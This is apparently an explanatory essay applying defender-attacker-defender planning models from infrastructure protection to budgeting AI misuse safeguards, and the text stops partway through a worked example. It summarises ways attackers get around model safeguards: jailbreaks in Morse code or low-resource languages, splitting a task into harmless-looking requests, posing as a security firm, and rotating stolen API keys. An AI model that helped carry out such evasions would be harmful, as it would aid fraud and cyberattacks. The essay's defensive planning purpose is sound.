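# Planning layered AI misuse safeguards as a defender-attacker-defender problem

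## The safeguards to be paid for and the planning question

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list several forms, including fraud and blackmail, non-consensual intimate images, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Developers, the companies that build and run the models, use several safeguards at once because each one sometimes fails. This approach is usually called defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates it with stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another.

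These safeguards take money, computing power and staff time. A developer has to divide those resources among them while people who want to get past the safeguards watch and adapt. Operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning under constraints, has a tool for such problems called the defender-attacker-defender model. A defender invests, an attacker who sees the investment strikes, and the defender then responds as well as it can with what is left. Researchers developed the model for power grids, pipelines and similar systems. It is an open question whether it can also guide an AI developer. Nobody appears to have published a solved three-stage model of misuse safeguards, and the nearest work is a handful of game models from 2025 and 2026.

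### One request, from sign-up to ban

Suppose someone wants a chatbot to write a program for breaking into a hospital's computers. The first obstacle comes at sign-up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks who its customers are, so that a banned user has trouble opening a new account and risks attracting suspicion by trying. Identity checks are a type of account control, as are access tiers, rate limits, suspensions and bans. These checks require some administration and inconvenience every honest customer.

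Once the user types the request, an input filter screens it. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless. In the scheme of Clymer and colleagues, it rejects a harmful request immediately and logs the incident. It runs on every request, so its computing cost grows with total traffic, even if few users are malicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on cheaper filters for Google's models, describes separate input and output classifiers as standard for the most advanced models, and warns that text-based ones can add significant delay and computing cost. The cheaper alternative is a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal signals instead of the text.

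A request that gets past the filter reaches the model, whose training should lead it to decline. Developers produce this tendency, called refusal, by training the model on examples of refusals and by rewarding answers that human or AI raters approve. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats it as an open question whether such methods can be made reliably robust. Most of the expense comes before release, in computing power and staff time for training. After that, a refusal costs the developer almost nothing, and the burden falls on honest users whose questions look like dangerous ones. Strictness can also vary by user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes training the model so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

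If the model begins to answer, an output filter checks the result. Clymer and colleagues' filter reviews the request and the answer together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an answer while the model is still producing it. Like input filters, output filters use computing power and add delay. A developer can also send a suspicious request to a less capable model instead of blocking it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 does this with certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An honest user then gets an answer, though probably a worse one.

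Some misuse can't be detected from any single message. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a would-be car thief who asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another about the wiring. A filter that judges each message alone would be unlikely to block either. Monitoring, the review of traffic across requests, sessions and accounts, can connect the two, but usually only after the user has the answers. It takes storage and reviewers' time, and it reduces customers' privacy because somebody has to keep the conversations to search them. The loss of privacy matters commercially. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the company's response to customers' feedback on data retention, a system in which businesses store the data on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves.

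Developers use what monitoring finds to decide which accounts to restrict. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer suspends a user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests, then warns them, then bans them. A person reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a similar process, in which OpenAI also bans the user's other accounts and hears appeals. Staff must spend time on each appeal and on vetting users who ask for lighter restrictions. Anthropic, for instance, offers vetted security and life-science professionals the model behind Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.1.

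The safeguards budget must also cover the search for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that pays rewards for reported jailbreaks, buys others on black markets, and updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. The search alone can be expensive. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) to search for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question, for GPT-5.6.

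Much of the burden of these safeguards is non-financial and falls on honest users. OpenAI concedes that the GPT-5.6 safeguards can create friction for them and lets them retry a prompt on a lower-capability model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that limits on Astra's cybersecurity abilities would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses. If a safeguard stops a hospital's security team from finding a flaw, the flaw stays open to attackers, so a planner cannot assume that stricter settings are safer.

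### The question as a budget problem

A developer can invest more in any one safeguard, but it cannot invest fully in all of them because money and computing power are limited, reviewers can read only so many conversations, and honest customers leave if the safeguards inconvenience them too much. The set of investments a developer makes within those limits is its safeguard plan.

A safeguard's value depends on what the rest of the plan leaves open, because misusers can switch to another method when one is blocked. Bengio and colleagues illustrate jailbreaks that include requests in Morse code and in Swahili, a language with less training data than English. Many current models resist these particular tricks, but perfecting a filter for English still gives little protection if the same request gets through in another language. The developer therefore can't simply rank safeguards by how much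 harm each is estimated to stop per dollar and buy from the top of the list until the money runs out, as it could if misusers didn't adapt.

The planner therefore has to ask which affordable plan will leave the least damage after attackers choose the best way around it and the developer responds with patches, bans and tighter filter settings.

### From Soviet railways to American power grids

Military planners faced a similar question in the 1950s, from the attacker's side. Harris and Ross (1955) wrote *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities* at RAND, a research organisation, for the US Air Force, to help commanders quickly estimate what a bombing plan would do to an enemy's railways. They used "interdiction" to mean interrupting railway movement by air power. The word now covers deliberately disabling parts of any system, or making them harder or more expensive to use,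 in order to hurt whoever depends on it.

Their map of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had 44 nodes, each standing for a railway district, and 105 links. They calculated that the network could carry 163,000 tons from the Soviet Union to its satellites, and they marked as "the bottleneck" a set of links with exactly that combined capacity. Destroying such a set, called a cut, would stop all the traffic. The mathematicians Ford and Fulkerson, who took up the problem at RAND, described it as finding the greatest possible flow. Schrijver corrected that description in *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems*, after the Pentagon declassified the report at his request in 1999. He showed that Harris and Ross wanted to find the cut.

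They also saw that damage depends on how the railway's operators respond. In one small example, two routes between a pair of towns carry 40 trains a day in total. Bombers cut the direct line, and subtracting its traffic leaves 10 trains a day on the detour. But the terminals at both ends can handle 40, so the operators might well run 15 to 18 trains on the detour. An estimate that leaves out this response overstates the damage. The later three-stage models include their last stage for the same reason.

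After the attacks of September 11, 2001, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, studied such networks from the owner's side. In *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) criticize standard reliability analysis for treating failures as random. A grid that survives any single breakdown may still collapse when someone picks the targets. They ask planners to assume instead that an attacker has limited means, uses them to do the most damage possible, and knows everything it needs to know. Public sources make the assumption about knowledge more plausible. According to a captured al Qaeda manual, at least 80 percent of information about an enemy is available from such sources, and Brown and colleagues found that they often contained everything needed for a devastating attack.

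They also object to priority lists. A town with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the centre, but with two trucks it would choose two sites away from the centre. The best plan for a larger budget need not contain the best plan for a smaller one, so buying items in ranked order can miss the best plan even when the top-ranked item is the best single purchase.

Their power-grid example estimates the cost of this mistake. In a standard test grid with 69 lines, the attacker could cut four and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost about $915,000 an hour in unserved demand. Protecting all four lines in that attack, a natural rule of thumb, and then spending the rest of the budget as well as possible reduced the cost to about $538,000. The optimal plan protected only two of the four and reduced it to about $421,000. The test case was modest, and the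 group could not yet solve the three-stage model for full-scale grids. Still, a developer that patches the worst known jailbreak first and then spreads the remaining budget is following much the same rule of thumb, and nobody has calculated how far that falls short of the optimal plan in AI.

Another of their examples, on the border near Yuma, Arizona, is closer to the problem of protecting a chatbot. An infiltrator looks for the route with the least chance of detection, and planners place sensors and patrols along the possible routes. The chance of detection was 4 percent with no improvements, and two progressively larger sets of visible defences raised it to 7 and 11 percent. Hidden sensors and surprise roadblocks raised it to 60 percent, though Brown and colleagues expected infiltrators to learn about them eventually.

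### Why borrow the model, and why hesitate

A misuser resembles that infiltrator more than a saboteur, since the misuser wants to get something out of a working system and must pass a series of obstacles to do so. OpenAI similarly describes its own defences as barriers along a chain of steps that an attacker must complete before severe harm occurs. The other conditions also seem to fit. The developer has a finite budget and an intelligent opponent, and much of the defence is visible, partly because developers publish descriptions of it and partly because anyone with an account can try a request and see what happens.

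The fit is worse for listing the attacks. Four strikes on 69 power lines allow fewer than a million combinations, which a computer could in principle check one by one. There is no such list of the ways to talk to a language model. Bengio and colleagues cite one effort that crowdsourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and they report that attackers consistently find new ones. Because developers need examples of an attack to train against it, Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a "cat and mouse" game. A planning model that searches a list for the worst attack will miss any worse attack that isn't on the list. Developers also have nothing like the strong point that Brown and colleagues found in their study of the US oil reserve in Louisiana, where guarding a ten-mile zone around each of two storage sites protected three-quarters of capacity against any number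 of strikes.

Measuring the damage is harder still. When attackers cut a power line, the loss is the demand that the grid fails to serve, which planners can calculate with the same equations used to run the grid. Harm from AI misuse happens outside the system, perhaps months later, to people who may never have used the AI, while the developer sees only a conversation. Clymer and colleagues need a separate model to link the conversation to the harm. It estimates how long novices would keep trying, how likely they would be to succeed, and how much of the harm would have happened without the AI. Its inputs include expert judgements collected by survey.

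## The three-stage game and its two-stage relatives

Planners write the three-stage game in reverse order. They start with the last move, in which someone runs the damaged system as well as possible, then add the attacker, and finally the defender's initial spending. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014), in *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems*, recommend this order because describing how the system runs is most of the work, and the other two stages are fairly easy to add after that.

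### The last move first

Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2015), in *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience*, use an invented fuel network with two depots and 14 customers who each want one barrel. Moving a barrel along one link costs $1, and the operator pays a $10 penalty for every customer who gets nothing.

Let y stand for the operator's decisions, here the amount of fuel to send along each link. Y is the set of all decisions that the network allows, and f(y) is the operating cost, here transport plus penalties. In other applications the cost can be lost lives or delays. The operator's problem is

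min over y in Y of f(y)

or, in words, to find the feasible decision with the lowest cost. With every link working, that cost is $25.

The attacker wants this lowest cost to be as high as possible. Let x be a list with one entry for each link, 1 if the attacker breaks it and 0 if not. X is the set of attacks within the attacker's means, for instance all lists with at most two 1s. Because broken links leave the operator fewer options, the feasible decisions now depend on the attack, and Y becomes Y(x). This gives the attacker-defender model:

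max over x in X, min over y in Y(x), of f(y)

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner part gives the operator's cheapest response to each attack, and the outer part gives the attack whose cheapest response costs the most. In the fuel network, the worst single break raises the cost to $33, but the operator can still supply every customer by a longer route. The worst pair of breaks raises the cost to $62, including $50 in penalties because five customers can no longer be supplied.

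The attacker-defender model contains no defences, despite its name. Brown and colleagues concede that "system operator" would describe its second player better. The model identifies weak points, but the planner must still decide what to do about them.

The defender-attacker model has the opposite gap. It includes the spending and leaves out the response. Let w be the list of defences that the planner buys, and W the set of all plans that the budget allows. The model is

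min over w in W, max over x in X, of f(w, x)

where f(w, x) is the damage that attack x does to a system with defences w. As an example, Brown and colleagues describe a city with fewer guard teams than subway stations. Each station has a value, a guard makes a station invulnerable, and the damage is the total value of the unguarded stations that the terrorists hit. Nobody has to work out how the trains run afterwards.

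The border study near Yuma also has this form, with f as the infiltrator's chance of getting through undetected. Brown and colleagues calculate that chance by multiplying the chances of escaping detection on each stretch of the route, which assumes the stretches are independent.

Two stages are enough when each target's contribution to the damage is easy to state. They are not enough for a power grid, where the harm from losing one line depends on which other lines still work and how the operator redirects the current. For such systems Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, write the full defender-attacker-defender model as

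min over w in W, max over x in X(w), min over y in Y(w, x), of f(y)

The planner chooses defences w, the attacker sees them and chooses x, and the operator sees both and chooses y. The set of possible attacks is now X(w), because a defence can put some attacks out of reach. The operator's options, Y(w, x), depend on what the planner built and what the attacker destroyed. In the simplest version, a defended line is invulnerable, so the system loses line k only if the attacker strikes it and the planner has left it undefended (x is 1 and w is 0 for that line). Besides fortification, which is spending that makes existing parts harder to attack, w can include spare capacity or an entirely new line.

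For any fixed plan w, the two inner steps give the plan's worst-case value, which is the damage after the attacker's best strike and the operator's best response. The first "min" selects the plan within budget that has the lowest worst-case value.

### Why the order of moves matters

A single worst-case calculation covers only the two inner steps, finding the most harmful attack on the system as it stands. In the three-stage game, each plan has its own worst case. On the 69-line test grid described earlier, a planner who can protect eight lines has more than eight billion ways to choose them, and each choice may lead the attacker to a different set of targets.

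The three-stage game also differs from a calculation of average losses. If storms or worn-out parts are the only danger, a planner can replace the "max" with an average over possible failures, weighted by their probability. People disagree about whether anyone can assign such probabilities to a deliberate attacker. The two methods can give quite different results. In a model of the seven bridges of Königsberg, Alderson and colleagues found that losing two bridges picked at random added 18.9 minutes to the average journey, while losing the worst two added 44.5.

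The outcome also depends on what each side can see. Suppose a city has two stations, each worth $10 million, with one guard team and one team of attackers. If the attackers can see the guards, they attack the other station and the city loses $10 million. If the city secretly tosses a coin to decide where to place the guards, the attackers run into them half the time, and the expected loss falls to $5 million. If the guards could wait to see which station the attackers chose, the city would lose nothing.

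The three-stage model describes the first of these situations. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other observes the commitment before choosing. The coin toss belongs to simultaneous games, in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice and often does best by being unpredictable. Tossing a coin does not help a defender whose opponent sees the result before acting. Brown and colleagues expect simultaneous games to be useful where secrecy is possible, as with the hidden sensors at Yuma, but they prefer the sequential game for visible defences.

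They base that choice on three assumptions: the two sides move in turn, the attacker has a perfect model of how the defender will run the system afterwards, and the attacker uses that knowledge to do the most harm. Brown and colleagues call the second and third assumptions strong but prudent, because a less capable attacker can only do less damage than the model predicts. This is a good reason to trust the worst-case value as an upper limit, provided that the planner has not underestimated the attacker's resources. It is a weaker reason to choose the plan itself, because another plan at the same cost might have done better against a less capable attacker.

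The formula also assumes that one side wants to minimize f and the other wants to maximize it. More general models allow the attacker to have a different goal. In the 2011 paper, Alderson and colleagues decline to use them for infrastructure because planners would have to infer the attacker's true goal from expert opinion that nobody can validate.

### Eight protected lines

The power-grid results of Brown and colleagues show why it is a mistake to start by protecting every line in the worst attack on the undefended grid. The grid has two areas, A and B, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs $1,000 in the model. An attacker who can cut four lines of the undefended grid does the most harm by cutting A18, A21, A23 and A26, all in area A. This attack costs $915,023 an hour, or about 915 megawatts of lost supply.

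If the planner uses four of the eight protections on those lines, as common sense suggests, the attacker instead cuts three lines in area B (B18, B23 and B26) and one in area A. Judging by their labels, the three B lines are the counterparts of lines the planner protected. The cost is $538,192 an hour.

The best plan costs $421,028 an hour. It protects A18 and A23 but leaves A21 and A26 open, which frees two protections for area B, where it protects four lines instead of the common-sense plan's two. The attacker still ignores A21 and A26. Attacking them together with A18 and A23 did great damage, but with A18 and A23 protected, the attacker can do more damage elsewhere.

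Both plans protect eight lines, but the common-sense plan leaves a cost almost 28 percent higher and achieves only about three-quarters of the possible reduction. Brown and colleagues suspect that the gap would be wider in practice, because they assumed the planner would place the last four protections optimally, which a real planner who had started with a rule of thumb probably wouldn't do. But the 28 percent comes from one small test grid on which attackers can cut only lines, all lines take equally long to repair, and demand never changes, so it doesn't establish how expensive the mistake usually is.

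### Seven bridges

In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler solved a puzzle about whether a walker could cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once. Alderson and colleagues turned the bridges into a defence problem small enough to follow by eye. Bridges a and b join the central island to one bank of the river, and c and d join it to the opposite bank. Bridges e, f and g connect the island and the two banks to a fourth piece of land. On a busy morning 7,600 people cross the city, and the average journey takes 37.6 minutes.

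After an attack, travelers find their own new routes without an operator directing them. The model's third stage approximates the result with the pattern of routes that minimizes total travel time, including time lost to congestion.

Here are the best plans against an attacker who can destroy two bridges, as calculated by Alderson and colleagues:

| Number of bridges protected | Best bridges to protect | Most harmful attack that remains | Average journey afterwards (minutes) |
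|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | c, d | 82.1 |
| 1 | c | a, b | 75.9 |
| 2 | b, d | c, g | 65.3 |
| 3 | b, c, d | a, f | 58.9 |
| 4 | b, c, f, g | a, d | 55.0 |

A city that can protect only one bridge should choose c, but one that can protect two should choose b and d and leave c unprotected. Similarly, d drops out of the best plan when the budget grows from three bridges to four. No single ranking of the bridges can produce all of these plans, because following a ranking only adds bridges as the budget grows. Alderson and colleagues considered whether using equally good alternative plans would make a single ranking work, and found that it would not.

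The switch follows from where the bridges are. If the city protects only c, the attacker destroys a and b, and the island loses both bridges to one bank. If the city protects b and d, the island keeps a bridge to each bank whatever the attacker does. Bridges a and b are substitutes, as are c and d, so it makes sense to protect one from each pair. A planner who assessed b alone would miss this reason for protecting it.

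Bridge b is in every one of the best plans for protecting two, three or four bridges, but it ranked only sixth of the seven when Alderson and colleagues calculated the effect of losing each bridge by itself. Losing c adds 9.2 minutes to the average journey, g adds 8.9, d adds 8.3 and b adds 6.4. A planner who used this ranking to choose two bridges to protect would pick c and g, neither of which is in the best pair.

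The gains are also uneven. Protecting one bridge saves 6.2 minutes after the worst attack. Protecting a second, along with the accompanying change of plan, saves another 10.6, and returns diminish only after that. A city that stopped at one bridge because the benefit seemed too modest would miss the largest gain.

Unlike the defender, the attacker has a perfect priority list in this city when no bridges are defended. The most damaging attack on one bridge is c, and the most damaging attack on two is c and d. Adding g cuts one bank off from the rest of the city, and no other three-bridge attack does more damage. An attacker who follows the order c, d, g will therefore have done the greatest possible damage for the number of bridges attacked, even if the police stop the attack partway.

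Alderson and colleagues then let the city add a new, invulnerable bridge directly between the two banks. With that bridge and one protected old one, the average journey after the worst two-bridge attack takes 53.5 minutes. This is better than protecting four old bridges and building none, although the study does not compare the prices. Adding the new bridge also changes the best old bridge to protect from c to d.

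### The most vital link

Even identifying the single most important part of a system can require this calculation. A planner might guess that it is the biggest link, the busiest link, or a link in the bottleneck. In their 2015 paper, Alderson and colleagues warn that the first two guesses fail even in simple problems where the aim is to push as much as possible through a network. In Königsberg, for instance, the busiest bridge is d, but it ranks third in the damage its loss would cause.

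Two small invented networks show how such rules go wrong. In the first, fuel flows from a depot to a pumping station through two pipes with capacities of 10 and 8, and from there to a town through two pipes with capacities of 7 and 3. The town can receive 10 units. The pipe with a capacity of 10 is the biggest and could carry the entire flow, but if it breaks, the pipe beside it still delivers 8 units. If the pipe with a capacity of 7 breaks, only 3 units arrive, so it is the most vital link even though it is not the biggest and need not be the busiest.

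Here the answer is in the bottleneck, the two pipes into the town. In the second network, one pipe with a capacity of 11 leads to the pumping station, and two pipes with a capacity of 5 each lead from there to the town. The two smaller pipes are the bottleneck, since together they carry only 10. But losing one of them cuts the flow by 5 units, while losing the large pipe, which is outside the bottleneck, stops the flow completely.

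No known simple rule reliably identifies the most vital link. The dependable method is to remove links and recalculate what the system can still do, which amounts to solving the attacker-defender model.

The most vital link does not have to belong to the most vital pair either. In the fuel network with 14 customers, the link whose loss does the most harm on its own is not in the worst pair, but it is in the worst set of three. Alderson and colleagues conclude that it usually makes no sense to give each component a single number for its importance, because that number would depend on which other components are lost with it.

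Trying attacks at random is also an unreliable shortcut, because it can make a system look much sturdier than it is. In the 2014 tutorial, Alderson and colleagues report a test on the Soviet railway network that Harris and Ross had mapped. For each number of cuts from one to seven, the test compared the worst possible attack with 10,000 random ones. The random attacks fell further short of the worst as the number of cuts grew, and seven well-chosen cuts stopped all traffic.

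### When a ranking is good enough

Risk analysts still commonly score each target separately by multiplying estimates of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The organisation then protects targets in order of score until the money runs out. The bridge and power line examples show that this can fail badly, but not that it always does.

Ranking works perfectly in the subway example. If every guard team costs the same and the harm from an attack on one station doesn't depend on attacks on others, the city should guard stations in order of value, starting with the most valuable. A larger budget lets it go further down the list. Rankings become unreliable when targets can substitute for one another or when attacks on several targets do extra harm in combination, because the benefit of protecting one target then depends on which others the planner protects.

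Even in connected systems, a single ranked list sometimes gives the best plan for each budget. Alderson and colleagues describe a real but unnamed power system in which they found the best plans for protecting one to five substations, and each larger plan adds one substation to the one before. They attribute this to equal costs and to the absence of other small groups of components whose joint loss would be especially harmful. The best plans for Königsberg with its new bridge also follow a fixed order (d, g, f, b) if the attacker can destroy only two bridges, but not if the attacker can destroy three. The planner learned that the list was safe by solving the full problem for each budget, and could not have told from the list itself.

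Ranking defences is not always wrong, but the value of each defence depends on the rest of the plan and on the attacker's means. The planner therefore has to compare whole sets of defences that fit the budget, and compare them again when the budget changes.

This is a problem for anyone who receives money in instalments. The city that protected c in its first year cannot easily move the concrete to b and d in its second. Koç and Morton's *Prioritization via Stochastic Optimization* (2015) offers a compromise. It keeps the ranked list that practitioners want but calculates the order, accounting for both the uncertainty in the problem and the best set of purchases once that uncertainty is resolved. The result is the best available list, but the purchases it recommends may still be worse than the best set for the budget that eventually arrives.

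An analyst can also use the three-stage model to measure how much resilience is lost when someone prefers a plan for other reasons. Alderson and colleagues imagine a San Francisco planner who insists on protecting the Golden Gate Bridge because it is a national icon, although the model's solution protects the Bay Bridge and the San Mateo Bridge. The analyst fixes the Golden Gate Bridge in the plan and solves for the best use of the remaining money. The difference between this plan's worst-case value and that of the original solution is the resilience the city gives up.

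## The safeguard problem written as a three-stage game

To use this model against AI misuse, a planner has to specify what the developer can buy, what the attacker can choose, what the developer can do afterwards, and what counts as damage. The closest proposals in AI do not specify all of this. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) suggests using Stackelberg games to decide which training data to audit, which subjects reviewers should test before release, and which of several models should handle a task. These are research directions, and they do not divide a budget among filters, refusals, monitoring and account controls. To do so, a developer has to adapt the infrastructure models and supply the missing numbers.

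### What each side chooses

The developer's first move is to choose a safeguard plan w, which has a 1 for each upgrade the developer buys and a 0 for each one it doesn't. An upgrade might be a better input filter, another round of refusal training, more reviewers or stricter identity checks. The set of allowed plans, W, needs a spending limit and probably also limits on delay and on how many honest requests the safeguards may block.

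The attacker's move x is now an attack route instead of a list of lines to break. An attack route is a way of getting harmful help that leads past certain safeguards. The simplest route is to ask for everything in one session, typically with a jailbreak.

Attackers can also split the task into requests that look harmless. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, probably backed by the Chinese state, that did this with Claude, the company's AI model. The group also told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. The attackers tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded with a few. Attackers can disguise the pieces further by mixing in innocent requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes a test in which every other request is innocent and unrelated to the task.

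Attackers can also abuse an account that the developer has reason to trust. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals stole customers' API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the requests appeared to come from its owner. A political hacker in the same report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the campaign's traffic blended in with the owners'.

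The safeguard problem reverses the roles in the fuel example, where the operator moved goods through a network and the attacker broke its links. Here the attacker moves through the network, and the developer carries out the interdiction by making its links harder to pass.

The attacker's limits also have to be measured in time, money and skill, rather than in the number of power lines a group could cut. Clymer and colleagues consider someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count an attempt as serious if it lasts more than two weeks. Such limits determine which routes belong in X. For example, a route that requires a stolen account doesn't belong if the attacker can't afford one. If the planner is only guessing at the attacker's resources, Brown and colleagues recommend solving the model for a range of them.

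For the response y, the developer can patch a jailbreak, ban accounts, tighten a filter or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model. In the espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days banning accounts as it identified them, and it later improved its classifiers. Unlike a grid operator, the developer can't calculate what each response would achieve and has to estimate it.

Clymer and colleagues calculate the damage f by multiplying the expected number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the expected damage from a success, then subtracting the harm that would have happened without the AI. A route model can start with just the chance of success and the expected damage from a success. The subtraction matters when attackers have good alternatives to the AI.

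### Turning the attacker's choice into a shortest path

An attacker has to get past every safeguard on a given route. If the safeguards work independently, the chance of success is the product of the bypass probabilities, as in the border study by Brown and colleagues. An attacker with a 50 percent chance of bypassing each of three safeguards gets past all three one time in eight.

An upgrade lowers one of those probabilities. If a better filter reduces its own bypass probability from 0.8 to 0.2, it multiplies the chance for the whole route by 0.25, whatever else is on the route. A planner can therefore describe each upgrade s by one multiplier for each route, m(s, x). If b(x) is the route's chance of success before any purchase, its chance under plan w is

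p(x, w) = b(x) × the product of m(s, x) over all upgrades s in the plan

Let V(x) be the damage from a success on route x. The developer's problem without a response is

min over w in W, max over x in X, of V(x) × p(x, w)

The third stage adds one more multiplier, g(y, x), for the effect of response y on route x:

min over w in W, max over x in X, min over y in Y, of V(x) × p(x, w) × g(y, x)

Logarithms turn the products into sums. Each safeguard is assigned a length equal to minus the natural logarithm of its bypass probability. A safeguard has length 0 if every attempt gets past it, 0.69 if half do, and 2.30 if a tenth do. The length of a route is the sum of its safeguards' lengths, and a longer route has a lower chance of success. If all successes do equal damage, the attacker's best route is the shortest one, and finding it is the same problem as finding the shortest road between two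 towns. Each upgrade lengthens some routes, and the developer tries to make the shortest route as long as possible.

Brown and colleagues used this transformation for the border near Yuma. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (Varshney and Wu, 2026) applies it to attacks on future mobile networks, in a two-stage game where the defender buys hardening and monitoring. Targets in this game can differ in value. The attacker maximizes ln V minus the length of the route, where V is the target's value, so it will accept a longer route to reach a more valuable target.

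Logarithms save work when routes branch, but not when there are only three routes. Ten safeguards with three ways around each make 59,049 routes but only 30 links, and standard algorithms can find the shortest route from the links without listing every route.

The same network can represent attackers who start in different places. In *New solution approaches for the maximum-reliability stochastic network interdiction problem* (2017), the defender knows only the probabilities of each attacker's starting point and destination. The defender installs sensors within a budget to minimise the attackers' average chance of success, assuming each takes their best path. For an AI developer, an attacker with a stolen key would start past the sign-up checks, while a newcomer would have to get through them first.

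The shortest-path method requires that the length of each link not depend on how the attacker reached it. A disguise that fools the filter may also fool the model's refusal training, in which case multiplying the two separate probabilities makes the route look harder than it is. Varshney and Wu suggest treating each factor as the chance of getting past a safeguard given that the attacker has reached it, which is the right quantity but still has to be measured.

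### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer faces three attack routes and can buy four upgrades. Each upgrade costs one unit, and the developer can buy it only once. All the numbers are invented.

| | Route 1: one session | Route 2: task spread over many harmless-looking requests | Route 3: abuse of a verified account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance of success | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
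| Filter (F) | × 0.25 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Refusals (M) | × 0.5 | × 0.8 | × 0.9 |
| Monitoring (L) | × 0.9 | × 0.3 | × 0.6 |
| Account controls (A) | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.3 |

The filter checks one request at a time, so it helps a lot against an open request but not at all against a task split into harmless-looking pieces. It also doesn't help on the verified-account route, which could happen if the developer relaxed it for trusted customers. Monitoring helps most against split tasks because it connects requests, and account controls help most against abused accounts. Better refusal training helps somewhat on every route.

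If every successful attack does the same damage, a plan's worst-case value is the highest chance of success it leaves on any route. There are only 16 possible plans, so a reader can check which are best by comparing them all.

| Units | Plan | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Refusals (best) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
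| 2 | Filter and monitoring (best) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Refusals and account controls | 0.14 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| 2 | Filter and refusals | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Filter, monitoring and account controls (best) | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.063 |

Refusals are the best single upgrade, but they are not in the best plan for two or three units, much as bridge c dropped out of the best plan in Königsberg. The best pair is the filter and monitoring, the two upgrades that look worst on their own. The filter alone leaves the split-task route at 0.30, and monitoring alone leaves the single-session route at 0.36, but each covers the route that the other leaves open.

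A developer who buys one upgrade at a time, each time choosing the best one given earlier purchases, ends up with refusals and then account controls. The worst case is then 0.168, which is 40 percent higher than with the best pair.

Concentrating on the most dangerous route does even worse. The filter and refusals together reduce the chance of success in a single session from 0.40 to 0.05, and a test of only that route would show a large improvement. But attackers can split the task instead and succeed with probability 0.24, the same as when the developer bought only refusals, so the filter does not reduce the worst case.

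The single-session route starts at a length of 0.92 and the split-task route at 1.20. The filter adds 1.39 to the single-session route. Monitoring adds 1.20 to the split-task route and a little to the single-session route, and both end at 2.41. The verified-account route is now the shortest, at 2.12, so account controls are the best upgrade to add next.

With three units, the single-session and split-task routes tie at 0.063. Varshney and Wu found a similar tie among several routes in their best design for a mobile network, and they described such ties as typical when protecting against a worst case. If one route were clearly the easiest, the defender would usually gain by moving some protection to it. Upgrades that come in whole units can prevent an exact tie, as they do here with two units.

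### How far the answer depends on the numbers

Brown and colleagues doubted the absolute detection probabilities in their border study but considered the comparisons between scenarios plausible. Plausible comparisons between routes would be enough here too, because doubling or halving every starting chance would leave the best plans unchanged.

But those comparisons can change which safeguard is best to add first. If the split-task route started at 0.36 instead of 0.30, account controls would narrowly beat refusals, with a worst case of 0.28 against 0.288. The filter and monitoring would still be the best pair.

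The best pair can also change if some successful attacks do more damage than others. Suppose a success through a verified account did twice as much damage as any other, perhaps because verified customers can use a more capable model. Account controls would then be the best first purchase, and refusals and account controls would be the best pair. The developer who bought one upgrade at a time chose this same pair, but bought refusals first. Kim and colleagues consider setting such damage values a central difficulty in their proposal for allocating reviewers, because the values should reflect rare, severe failures rather than average error.

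### What the response changes

Suppose the developer can respond after it sees which route the attacker has taken, but has time for only one of two responses. A patch multiplies success by 0.4 on the single-session route and has no effect on the other two. An account sweep, in which staff look for and ban suspicious accounts, multiplies success by 0.9 on the split-task route and 0.5 on the verified-account route, and has no effect on the single-session route. These numbers are also invented, and the example assumes campaigns that last long enough for a response to interrupt them.

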